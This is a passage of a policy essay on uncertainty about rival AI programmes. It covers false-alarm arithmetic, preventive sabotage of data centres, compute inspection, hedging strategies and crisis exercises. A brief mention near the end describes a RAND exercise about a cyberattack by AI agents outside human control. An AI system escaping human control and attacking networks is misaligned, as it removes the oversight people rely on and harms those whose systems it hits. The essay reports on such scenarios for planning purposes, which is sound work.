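Imagine that in any given year there is a 2 percent chance that a rival makes a decisive secret push. Monitoring detects 80 percent of real pushes, and it raises false alarms in 10 percent of the other years. Out of 1,000 such years, 20 would contain a real push, and agencies would detect 16 of them. They would also raise 98 false alarms in the remaining 980 years. The chance that an alarm is right is then

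(0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.1) = 16 / 114 ≈ 14 percent

No alarm would sound in 886 of the years, and in four of those, or about 0.5 percent, the rival would be making a real push. An alarm thus raises the estimated probability of a secret push sevenfold, but six out of seven alarms are false.

Changing one number at a time gives these results:

| Change | Chance of a real push after an alarm | Chance after silence |
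|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 0.5% |
| Yearly chance of a push is 1% | 7% | 0.2% |
| Yearly chance of a push is 5% | 30% | 1.2% |
| Monitoring detects 50% of pushes | 9% | 1.1% |
| Monitoring detects 95% of pushes | 16% | 0.1% |
| False alarms in 20% of other years | 8% | 0.5% |
| False alarms in 1% of other years | 62% | 0.4% |

Better detection makes the absence of an alarm more reassuring but makes an alarm only slightly more credible. Even monitoring that caught every real push would raise the probability that an alarm is real from 14 percent to only 17. Reducing false alarms would raise it much more. The probability also depends heavily on how likely a push was before the alarm, which nobody can measure.

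A second source helps if it is independent. If it were as reliable as the first, a second alarm would raise the chance of a real push from 14 to 57 percent, and no alarm would lower it to 3.5 percent. Two agencies interpreting the same satellite photograph are not independent, and a leader might mistake their agreement for confirmation.

### Why a leader might still attack

A leader could understand that an alarm is probably false and still order an attack. Let *P* be the chance that the push is real, *s* the chance that sabotage stops it, *L* the loss from total defeat and *C* the cost of attacking. On these terms an attack is worthwhile if

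P × s × L > C

If sabotage always worked, an alarm with a 14 percent chance of being right would justify an attack for any leader who thought defeat more than about seven times as bad as the consequences of attacking. After a year without an alarm, an attack would be justified only for a leader who thought defeat more than about 220 times as bad. Intelligence therefore affects the decision only for leaders whose estimates fall between those two figures. A leader who considers defeat infinitely bad would attack with or without an alarm, and so would have no use for monitoring.

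Attacking a nuclear-armed rival could also start a nuclear war. If that would be exactly as bad as defeat, an attack makes sense only if the chance of starting one is below *P* × *s*. If sabotage works half the time, that limit is 7 percent after an alarm and about 0.2 percent after silence. These calculations leave out the option of waiting for more evidence, which is attractive if a recursion takes years but much less so if it takes weeks.

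Leaders' beliefs about AI may matter more than its actual capabilities. Mueller argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that fear of a disarming attack could lead a state to strike first even if such an attack were technically impossible. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advised the US government about an imagined AGI crisis. Those who thought AGI would favour whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures, presumably including checks on how often such alarms had been wrong.

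Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine what makes preventive attacks over AI more likely. The newsletter Import AI concludes from their work that telling leaders how powerful AI may become could make them more likely to attack, but that keeping them uninformed is hard to defend.

### After a false alarm

If a country has a 10 percent chance of a false alarm each year, it has a 65 percent chance of raising at least one over ten years in which its rival makes no real push. If two countries watch each other and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them raises a false alarm in that time rises to 88 percent.

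Arnold describes how such an alarm might arise. China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, and American analysts conclude that it is surging ahead in AI. Washington then sabotages the data centres. Beijing knows that it had no secret project, so it sees an unprovoked attack. It might retaliate against American data centres and hide its remaining work, which would strengthen Washington's suspicions. American agencies might never discover their mistake if the attack destroyed the evidence.

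A government may also attack because it expects its rival to attack on a mistaken estimate. If Beijing thinks Washington wrongly believes that China is close to superintelligence, it may strike before Washington does. Chinese agencies would then have to judge what American agencies thought of Chinese progress, as well as what American laboratories were doing.

Covert sabotage adds another source of error, because large training runs can also fail on their own. A company might suspect sabotage after an ordinary fault, or mistake real sabotage for one. Russia could damage an American laboratory and leave clues pointing to China. Hendrycks and Khoja expect early, limited attacks to serve as warnings that a rival has crossed a line. A warning works only if the rival knows that someone attacked it and who did, so an attacker who wants to send one cannot disguise the attack as an accident.

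### What agreed inspection would add

Hendrycks and Khoja think governments will not open their data centres to rivals for verification without a strong reason, which the threat of sabotage could provide. Delaney thinks a stable balance depends on verification, since a government that cannot check what its rival is doing will be tempted to break out first.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide inspectors' work into checking that declared data centres are doing what their operators claim and looking for large undeclared ones. A declaration would give an intelligence agency the number and type of chips at a site, which it otherwise has to infer from fans and power lines. Inspectors could catch a false entry by counting the chips.

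Inspectors could use chip records to work out how many chips the declarations should add up to. This is practical because a few companies control the supply. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, one makes the most advanced lithography machines, and TSMC makes nearly all the advanced logic chips. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to its data centre. Older chips are harder to trace. Using Epoch AI's figures, Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million AI chips, of which 15.7 million have a known corporate owner. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

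On-site checks could show what the chips are doing, which satellites cannot. In one method, sensors measure the site's power use, and inspectors use the readings to calculate how much computing took place. The operator declares its jobs, and the inspectors rerun samples of them on a small cluster that both sides trust. They then check whether the declared jobs account for all the computing. If the sensor readings imply 100 units of work and the declared jobs account for only 70, the operator has to explain the other 30.

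Baker and colleagues describe six methods that work largely independently of one another:

| Method | What it could reveal | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | What each chip has been doing | Serious unsolved security problems |
| Devices that intercept data between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared job | Needs new devices and testing |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether declared jobs account for all the computing | Unsolved technical problems |
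| Whistleblower programmes | Hidden sites and false declarations | Ready, but effectiveness is unclear |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Simple, but people may lie |
| National intelligence | Clues about where to inspect | Available now, but hard for others to check |

Inspection would help most by reducing false alarms. An inspector who confirmed that a suspicious Chinese data centre was running a cloud service could end the alarm before anyone attacked. If inspections cut the false-alarm rate in the example from 10 percent to 1 percent, 62 percent of the remaining alarms would be correct. The agreement could also make refusing an inspection a violation, as Baker and colleagues suggest, and a refusal would be much easier to recognise than an intelligence recursion.

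### Why rivals might refuse

Vaynman and Volpe, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in an arms-control "dead zone" because military and civilian AI are so alike that inspectors would see both military and commercial secrets. Baker and colleagues want devices that analyse a site's data privately and report only whether the site complies. The devices would need thorough testing, and each side would have to trust that the other had not tampered with them. American companies are wary even of American evaluators, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's report showed.

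Both governments would have reasons to hesitate before declaring their data centres. A full Chinese declaration would reveal smuggled chips, and Beijing would have to trust security features in chips that American companies had designed. Washington would have to tell Beijing where the largest American AI projects were and how much computing each used. Either list would help a rival plan sabotage, so threatening to attack data centres gives the other side a reason not to declare them.

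*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control for years. The agreements of the early 1970s relied instead on "national technical means", such as satellites and seismographs. Later treaties continued to protect this monitoring by forbidding each side to interfere with it, according to Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). A similar AI agreement could forbid governments to disguise data centres. This would help intelligence agencies find large sites, but not determine what the chips inside were doing.

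Moscow eventually changed its mind. From 1988, American inspectors monitored the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. By then both governments had agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles, so they had something specific to verify. The United States and China have no comparable agreement on AI.

### What is feasible now

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this kind of gate monitoring as highly feasible for data centres within two years. Inspectors would watch what enters and leaves, mainly to stop anyone from secretly moving chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers physical inspections possible today, though they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The highest level of assurance, meant to detect active deception, is not yet feasible.

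*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that when inspectors cannot be sure what chips are doing, the operator must switch them off and inspectors must verify that they stay off. This crude solution needs little new technology, but it would be extremely expensive for a company with customers to serve.

Small undeclared sites are hard to detect. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, outsiders can usually detect a site with 10,000 H100 equivalents, which uses about 10 MW, because its cooling plant is unusually large for the size of the building. At 1,000 H100 equivalents, the coolers resemble those of a hospital or hotel. A site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones.

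Those results are for sites that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a country could deliberately conceal sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult. Their detection threshold comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

A hidden site with 100,000 H100 equivalents would have about 9 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. But if the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling fourfold a year, such a site could do in about 21 months what now takes all of Colossus 2. An agreement that limited only chips would therefore become less reliable over time.

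Limiting research as well would slow this down, but such limits are even harder to verify. Scher cites a study that found developers had needed fewer than eight H100 equivalents for about half of the innovations behind DeepSeek's V3 and Meta's Llama 3. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at a larger scale, so researchers would still need bigger and more visible clusters to test them.

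Scher therefore gives much of his attention to people. He estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the relevant skills, few enough that inspectors could interview many of them. His 28 proposals include resident auditors, like those the United States has stationed at its nuclear power plants since 1978, and rewards for whistleblowers. China might learn more from whistleblowers than the United States would, because informing on the government is far more dangerous in China. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

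He also proposes short-notice inspections of suspected sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members the right to demand such inspections, and the inspected country may not refuse, but no member has ever used that right. A government might hesitate to demand an AI inspection because it would be embarrassed if the inspectors found an ordinary data centre, or because its rival could demand one in return.

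## How to plan when a rival's progress is unknown

Until inspectors can visit a rival's data centres, governments have to plan with estimates that may be badly wrong. They can *hedge*, which means acting now to limit the damage if an estimate is wrong. For example, a government that believes it leads in AI might still repair the software that runs its power grid, in case a rival's hacking model is better than estimated.

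Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, published in Foreign Affairs, argue for such preparation in general. They recall how events upended the plans of three American presidents. George W. Bush wanted fewer commitments abroad until the attacks of September 11. Barack Obama was trying to leave the Middle East when the Arab revolutions drew him back, and Joe Biden hoped for "stable and predictable" relations with Moscow until Russia invaded Ukraine. Officials could foresee many of the trends behind these events but mostly hadn't planned for the hardest forms they might take. Chorev and Predd think AI could force a similar scramble this decade, perhaps within a single presidential term.

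Their title is more alarming than their advice. They don't claim to know how AI will develop, and they want both optimists and sceptics to be ready to change their plans. A government can plan for China announcing AGI without starting a crash programme of its own today, so much of the case against assuming the worst doesn't apply to them. They also predict, probably rightly, that some ideas that look unnecessary now will seem obvious in hindsight. But other ideas will still look unnecessary, and a government that can't afford them all needs a way to choose.

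### Eight possible worlds

Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, also in Foreign Affairs, proposed one. Jake Sullivan was Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, a law student at Yale, had built AI systems for the US government. They argue that confident policies rest on hidden assumptions about three questions:

- Will AI advance to superintelligence, or will it level off for a long time with uneven abilities?
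- Can rivals copy a breakthrough quickly, or is catching up slow and costly?
- Is China racing to the frontier, or is it concentrating on using AI and copying the leaders later?

Two answers to each question give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible worlds, and Sullivan and Feldman suggest different American priorities in each:

| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Main American priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
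| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Possible emergency national effort, strict export controls, talks on restraint |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Protect the lead and slow down for safety |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Strengthen defences, cooperate against rogue users |
| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use a short lead to strengthen defences |
| 5 | Levels off | Hard | Racing | Steady research funding and wide use of AI |
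| 6 | Levels off | Hard | Not racing | Safety, and sharing the benefits widely |
| 7 | Levels off | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems abroad quickly |
| 8 | Levels off | Easy | Not racing | Deployment, as with 5G phone networks |

A planner can then test a policy against every row. A state-led effort like the Manhattan Project makes sense in World One and hardly anywhere else. In World Three it would add little security, because rivals would soon copy whatever it built.

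Export controls on chips do better. Sullivan and Feldman would enforce them as strictly as possible in World One, and in World Five the controls would still slow China down. In World Three their value depends on why copying is easy. If China has good chips of its own, the controls are nearly useless, but if it relies on theft or distillation, they still give the United States more time. In World Seven they help less and in extreme cases might hurt the United States.

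Policymakers would start by choosing a *base case*, the world they think most likely, and asking whether each policy makes sense there. They would then look for ways to soften the worst outcomes in the most dangerous worlds, even if those worlds are unlikely. They would also check whether each policy works in several worlds, whether the government could reverse it, and how much harm it would do if the base case were wrong. Sullivan and Feldman also want a plan ready for each world, and they want intelligence agencies to watch for signs of a shift from one world to another and update the odds.

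This last job is hard because the third question is about something China might hide. Sullivan and Feldman admit that in World Four, China could be racing in secret. The three answers also affect each other. Sullivan and Feldman expect that China would probably start racing overnight if the United States reached superintelligence, so Worlds Two and Four might not last long. Giving even odds to each answer and treating them as independent would put every world at 12.5 percent, which ignores this link.

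None of the eight worlds starts with China ahead, a possibility Sullivan and Feldman mention only briefly, under World One, where Washington would have to limit the harm. Chinese planners could use the first two questions unchanged, but they would learn little from asking whether America is racing, since its companies say openly that they are. They would do better to ask how good American companies' internal models are and what Washington would do with a large lead.

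### Three policies and three possible rivals

Suppose a government's agencies believe a rival is behind, but it could be behind, level or secretly ahead. The government can trust the estimate and carry on as before, hedge with moderate spending on defences and preparation, or start a crash programme. The table gives an invented loss for each combination of the government's choice and the rival's true position, on a scale where 10 is the worst. The expected losses are based on a 70 percent chance that the rival is behind, a 20 percent chance that it is level and a 10 percent chance that it is ahead.

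| Policy | Rival behind | Rival level | Rival secretly ahead | Expected loss | Worst loss | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the estimate | 0 | 4 | 10 | **1.8** | 10 | 7 |
| Hedge | 2 | 2 | 7 | 2.5 | 7 | **4** |
| Crash programme | 6 | 4 | 3 | 5.3 | **6** | 6 |

The expected loss weights each loss by its chance. For trusting the estimate, it is

(0.7 × 0) + (0.2 × 4) + (0.1 × 10) = 1.8

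which is the lowest of the three. A government that wants to make its worst possible loss as small as possible would choose the crash programme instead. This rule ignores the chances completely, so it would give the same answer if a hidden lead had a one in a million chance of being real.

*Regret* is the difference between a policy's loss and the loss from the best policy for that situation. If the rival is secretly ahead, the lowest possible loss is 3, so a government that trusted the estimate would have a regret of 7. Hedging is best by this rule because its regret never exceeds 4. Three reasonable ways of choosing thus lead to three different policies on the same facts, so two officials who agree completely about China may still disagree about a crash programme.

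The best choice also depends on the chances. At 50, 30 and 20 percent, the expected losses become 3.2 for trusting the estimate, 3.0 for hedging and 4.8 for the crash programme, so hedging is narrowly best. If the chance that the rival is level stays at 20 percent, trusting the estimate is best until the chance of a hidden lead reaches 24 percent. Hedging is best from 24 to 45 percent, and the crash programme is best above that. To be useful, an agency only needs to know roughly whether the chance of a hidden lead is above or below 24 percent, because a government would act the same way at 5 percent as at 20.

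The same numbers put a price on better intelligence. A government that always knew the truth could choose the best policy each time, for an expected loss of

(0.7 × 0) + (0.2 × 2) + (0.1 × 3) = 0.7

Perfect knowledge would therefore reduce the loss by 1.1 points compared with trusting the estimate. With the second set of chances, it would reduce the loss by 1.8 points compared with hedging. Intelligence is more valuable when a government is less sure of its estimate, but even perfect intelligence can't eliminate the loss.

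The 6 for a needless crash programme is perhaps the most disputable number in the table. The programme costs the same money whatever the rival has done, and its total loss is only 3 if the rival is ahead, so at least half of the 6 must be other harm, such as starting a race that would not have happened otherwise. Someone who thinks this harm is negligible might give the programme a loss of 3 in all three situations. Its greatest regret and its worst loss would then both be the smallest of any option, and at the second set of chances its expected loss would equal that of hedging. People who fear missed warnings and people who fear false alarms are partly disagreeing about this number.

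### Defences that work whoever is ahead

Better network defences are the clearest example of a hedge. Cyberattacks have seldom decided anything important between states, and Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, thinks the biggest constraint has been a shortage of experts. AI could ease that shortage, so a rival with a secret hacking model might suddenly do far more damage than its past attacks suggest.

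Fist told Congress that testing American models before release would not give enough protection, because foreign developers would soon publish models with similar abilities. He proposed *pre-deployment hardening*, in which a company that finds its new model can break into certain systems would warn the government and the systems' operators, then use the model to find and repair flaws before comparable models spread. Anthropic did something similar when it first gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, so defenders have roughly that long to make repairs. They would have no such head start against a covert project that was already ahead, but it could not exploit the flaws they had already repaired.

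Strengthening computer defences takes scarce engineers, and hospitals and power companies can't easily switch off old equipment to update it. Spy agencies lose access to foreign computers when someone repairs the flaws they were using. But the defences also work against criminals and against AI systems that act on their own. Jackson (2026) makes an economic argument in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience helps a country compete, because its gain from AI depends on how much of the benefit remains after accidents, misuse and disruption.

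Better biological surveillance is also a fairly safe purchase, because natural diseases will keep arriving whatever happens in AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten crisis exercises with 119 officials, analysts and specialists. In the scenario, an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic while several states and other groups try to get similar weapons. Participants ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as the most urgent need. The ranking can't show that biology deserves money before cybersecurity, since people who have just spent hours on an imaginary pandemic will naturally favour defences against one.

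Equipment that lasts for decades needs a different kind of hedge. Pruet and colleagues imagine that from 2030 AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the old pace, and this could happen before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines first goes on patrol. These submarines deter attack because they are hard to find. A government can guard against a breakthrough in detection by keeping other ways to retaliate, such as bombers and land-based missiles. This is expensive, and the rival may see the extra weapons as a threat.

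Frelinger and Mueller build a strategy from measures like these. They think the United States should give priority to avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course AI takes, and keep as many options open as possible. They don't try to win the race to AGI or slow it down. The strategy is weakest if a rival gains an advantage so large that no ordinary defence can withstand it, so anyone who thinks that likely will want more than resilience.

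### Red teams and official dissenters

Langan Riekhof and Lin propose red teams in which engineers work under a rival's constraints. The teams would guard against being surprised by a rival that has done more with its resources than anyone thought possible. They would build prototypes and run laboratory experiments as well as discuss scenarios.

If a team limited to the chips available to a Chinese laboratory trained a strong model, the government would know that the rival could have done the same, but not whether it had. A failure would be much weaker evidence about the rival, which might have better engineers or an idea the team missed. The exercise would take good people away from other work, and a successful team would produce a training recipe worth stealing. The exercise would still be useful if the rival turned out to be behind, because a cheaper way to train models is valuable to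 anyone.

Other red teams study what a rival would do with AI it already has. In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, an AI agent played China in a cyber game against an American side. The agent first disrupted the contractors that supply the US military. When the Americans kept trying to defend everything, it attacked undefended logistics software and corrupted the data that planners used to schedule cargo.

Langan Riekhof and Lin warn that red teams fail when members know too little about how the other side thinks and act as they themselves would. An AI player could have the same fault if most of what it learned about Chinese strategy came from American writers.

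They also want policymakers to have a permanent devil's advocate to make them consider and prepare for unlikely events. Israeli and American intelligence have long had people whose job is to dispute the prevailing view. Moving this role closer to decision makers could help, because they are the ones who set warnings aside. But Betts's doubts about devil's advocates apply here too, and leaders can easily discount an objection from someone whose job is to object.

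### Signs that trigger a prepared response

A government can also decide in advance what it would do if certain signs appeared. This guards against a slow or panicked reaction more than against the surprise itself. In June 2026, US government action made two of the most capable American models unavailable worldwide for 18 days. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues for having intermediate steps ready.

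Such a plan might respond to weak evidence with cheap, easily reversed steps. If a rival's leading laboratory stopped publishing, agencies could collect more information and put a red team to work. If an unfamiliar model seemed to be behind a series of intrusions, the government could order emergency repairs and give defenders access to the best American models. It would consider a crash programme only on strong evidence from independent sources. In the example of a rival's secret push, one alarm was right 14 percent of the time, and a second independent alarm raised this to 57 percent. If the loss table used these figures as the chances of a hidden lead and kept the chance of being level at 20 percent, the expected-loss rule would not justify even hedging after one alarm, but it would justify the crash programme after two.

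Planning mostly takes officials' time. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025) recommend contingency plans for different AI scenarios and a working group of agencies, led jointly by the White House's science office and the National Security Council, to coordinate policy. Langan Riekhof and Lin would add rehearsals, trusted spokespeople and instructions for the public, like the crisis handbooks that Nordic governments send citizens. They also suggest that agencies work out now which old secrets would do the most harm if a quantum computer broke today's encryption. The same exercise would be useful for the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026.

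In a 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Sullivan gave a political reason for preparing early. He thinks Congress acts on complicated technical subjects only after something has happened in the real world. Since nobody can be confident yet about which rules are right, he would develop rules in advance and decide later whether to use them.

Prepared responses carry risks too. A rival that learned which signs would trigger a response could avoid showing them, or fake them to provoke an expensive reaction. A rigid plan could also commit a government to escalating on a false alarm, so the more serious steps should require a new decision at the time.

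### What crisis exercises have found

RAND's "Day After" exercises are probably the largest public effort to rehearse such decisions. Participants act as the president's senior advisers during an imaginary AI crisis and try to agree on a recommendation. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* puts the total so far in the hundreds. Rich Girven, a RAND researcher, describes the exercises as a way to bring structured feedback into a policy field that is still largely speculative.

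*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions about a rival's progress. Participants first received American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. They later learned that a leading American company said it had crossed a threshold that amounted to AGI and was asking for government support.

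Participants had to judge whether either technical claim was credible, and the company had an obvious interest in being believed. They also argued about what was holding American companies back. Many wanted more investment and looser energy rules, and some proposed letting companies use sensitive or even classified government data.

Participants' advice depended heavily on what they already believed about AGI. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about dangers to humanity wanted to hinder China's work or speed up America's. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing. Everyone had the same reports about China, so more intelligence about its programme would probably not have settled the argument. Participants wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether the first country to reach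 AGI would have a lasting advantage.

A useful variation would give several groups identical reports but vary whether they were accurate. In some sessions the Chinese programme would be real, and in others the reports would be based on a boast or a misread document. Organisers could then see which recommendations did the most harm when the estimate was wrong.

Other RAND exercises concern surprises that don't require a rival state. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions about a cyberattack by AI agents outside human control. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 games about severe economic disruption.

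The exercises cost little compared with weapons or data centres, though senior officials' time is scarce. They can't show how likely a crisis is, because the people who design them invent the crisis. They may be more useful for making the problem feel real. One expert told Pruet and colleagues, "We don't have an information gap, we have a visceral belief gap."

### Reserve computing power

In a crisis, a government might need a lot of computing, perhaps to search its software for flaws or design a vaccine. Pruet and colleagues suggest measuring *compute mobilisation latency*, the time between deciding to use computing for a national purpose and having it available. A country with fewer chips could be better prepared if it could redirect them faster.

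A count of chips is a poor guide to a country's position in an emergency, because governments may differ in the share they could take over quickly. If the United States has 15 million H100 equivalents and could take over 10 percent of them within a month, it gets 1.5 million. If China has 2.8 million and could take over 60 percent in the same time, it gets almost 1.7 million. These percentages are invented, and Beijing could not commandeer chips that its companies rent abroad.

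The government could buy chips and leave them idle, which would be the most reliable reserve but also the most wasteful. If national computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, a reserve equal to 5 percent of the total shrinks to 2 percent within a year unless the government keeps buying. Paying companies for priority access would be cheaper, since the companies could use the chips until the government needed them. But their customers would lose service during an emergency, and the government would need to test the arrangement to know how long the switch takes.

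A small reserve of this kind would help in many emergencies, but a very large one, kept ready for an all-out effort to catch up, would be useful mainly if the rival is ahead. Pruet and colleagues note that a nation could also invest too much in the wrong kind of AI and end up weaker than one that spent its money better.

### Channels to the rival

A direct line between leaders guards mostly against false alarms and accidents that look like attacks. If a Chinese AI system disrupted an American port, for instance, Beijing could say it was an accident and share technical details that might confirm it. Gardels, in *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, credits constant contact between leaders and the openness that came with arms control for helping the superpowers avoid nuclear war. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after messages during the Cuban missile crisis had taken hours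 to arrive.

A hotline can't reveal a hidden lead, since a government concealing one would deny it. A hotline costs almost nothing to run, but a rival could use it to give false reassurance. It is also useless if the other side won't answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

Egan and colleagues recommend a narrower kind of contact, in which governments, including adversaries, compare methods for dealing with AI incidents as they happen. This would give the engineers who handle an incident some idea of whom to call and what information to ask for. It might also be easier to agree on than limits on AI, because neither side would have to slow down or open its data centres.

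### Which measures governments have adopted

Most of these measures would still be worth something if the rival turned out to be behind:

| Measure | If the rival is not ahead | If it is secretly ahead | Adoption so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger networks | Stops criminals and runaway AI | Reduces the damage | Under way, unevenly |
| Biological surveillance | Detects natural outbreaks | Gives earlier warning of an attack | Partial |
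| Red teams under a rival's constraints | May find cheaper methods | May reveal what the rival can do | No well-known public programme |
| Signs and prepared responses | Prevents overreaction | Saves time | Many proposals, few public plans |
| Crisis exercises | Exposes gaps in authority | Speeds up decisions | Widespread |
| Priority access to computing | Helps in other emergencies | Supports defence | Legal powers exist |
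| Channels to the rival | Calms false alarms | Helps only if the rival will talk | Limited and intermittent |
| Crash programme | Mostly wasteful, and may start a race | May recover lost ground | Proposed |

Large idle reserves of chips and preparations for sabotage belong in the same category as the crash programme. Red teams are harder to classify, because the dangerous models that Zelikow and colleagues want governments to build would also help against terrorists but could leak. In January 2026 the Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported on a meeting where two members of Congress and outside experts looked for "no regrets" actions against AI risks. The phrase slightly overstates the case, since even a useful defence takes money and engineers from other work.

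Exercises have spread fastest, perhaps because they commit nobody to anything. In July 2026, members of Congress took part in one at CSIS about AI-enabled Chinese cyberattacks during a conflict over Taiwan (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). Shamir, van Soest and colleagues had 15 to 20 senior officials at a time play cabinet members in Germany, the Netherlands and France (2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). Canada's Privy Council Office helped host a day of scenarios in 2025 (CIGI, *AI National Security Scenarios*). Chinese agencies may run similar exercises, but they publish little about them.

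The United States has also made some progress on defences. According to Kraprayoon and Ee's *When AI runs the operations*, the national cyber strategy of March 2026 promises to adopt AI agents quickly for "network defense and disruption". "Disruption" covers attacks on other countries' networks, which Beijing will notice. In biology, the Trump administration took up a Biden-era proposal to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

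The United States and China have had little official dialogue on AI. Their officials discussed its risks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, the Atlantic Council's *Trump and Xi should rethink how to run the AI race* (2026) called for frontier AI to top the agenda when Trump and Xi met. Sullivan describes the Biden approach as "compete like hell, but intensively manage that competition". Managing the competition would have taken far fewer resources than competing, yet by the end of Biden's term the two governments had held only one formal round of talks on AI.
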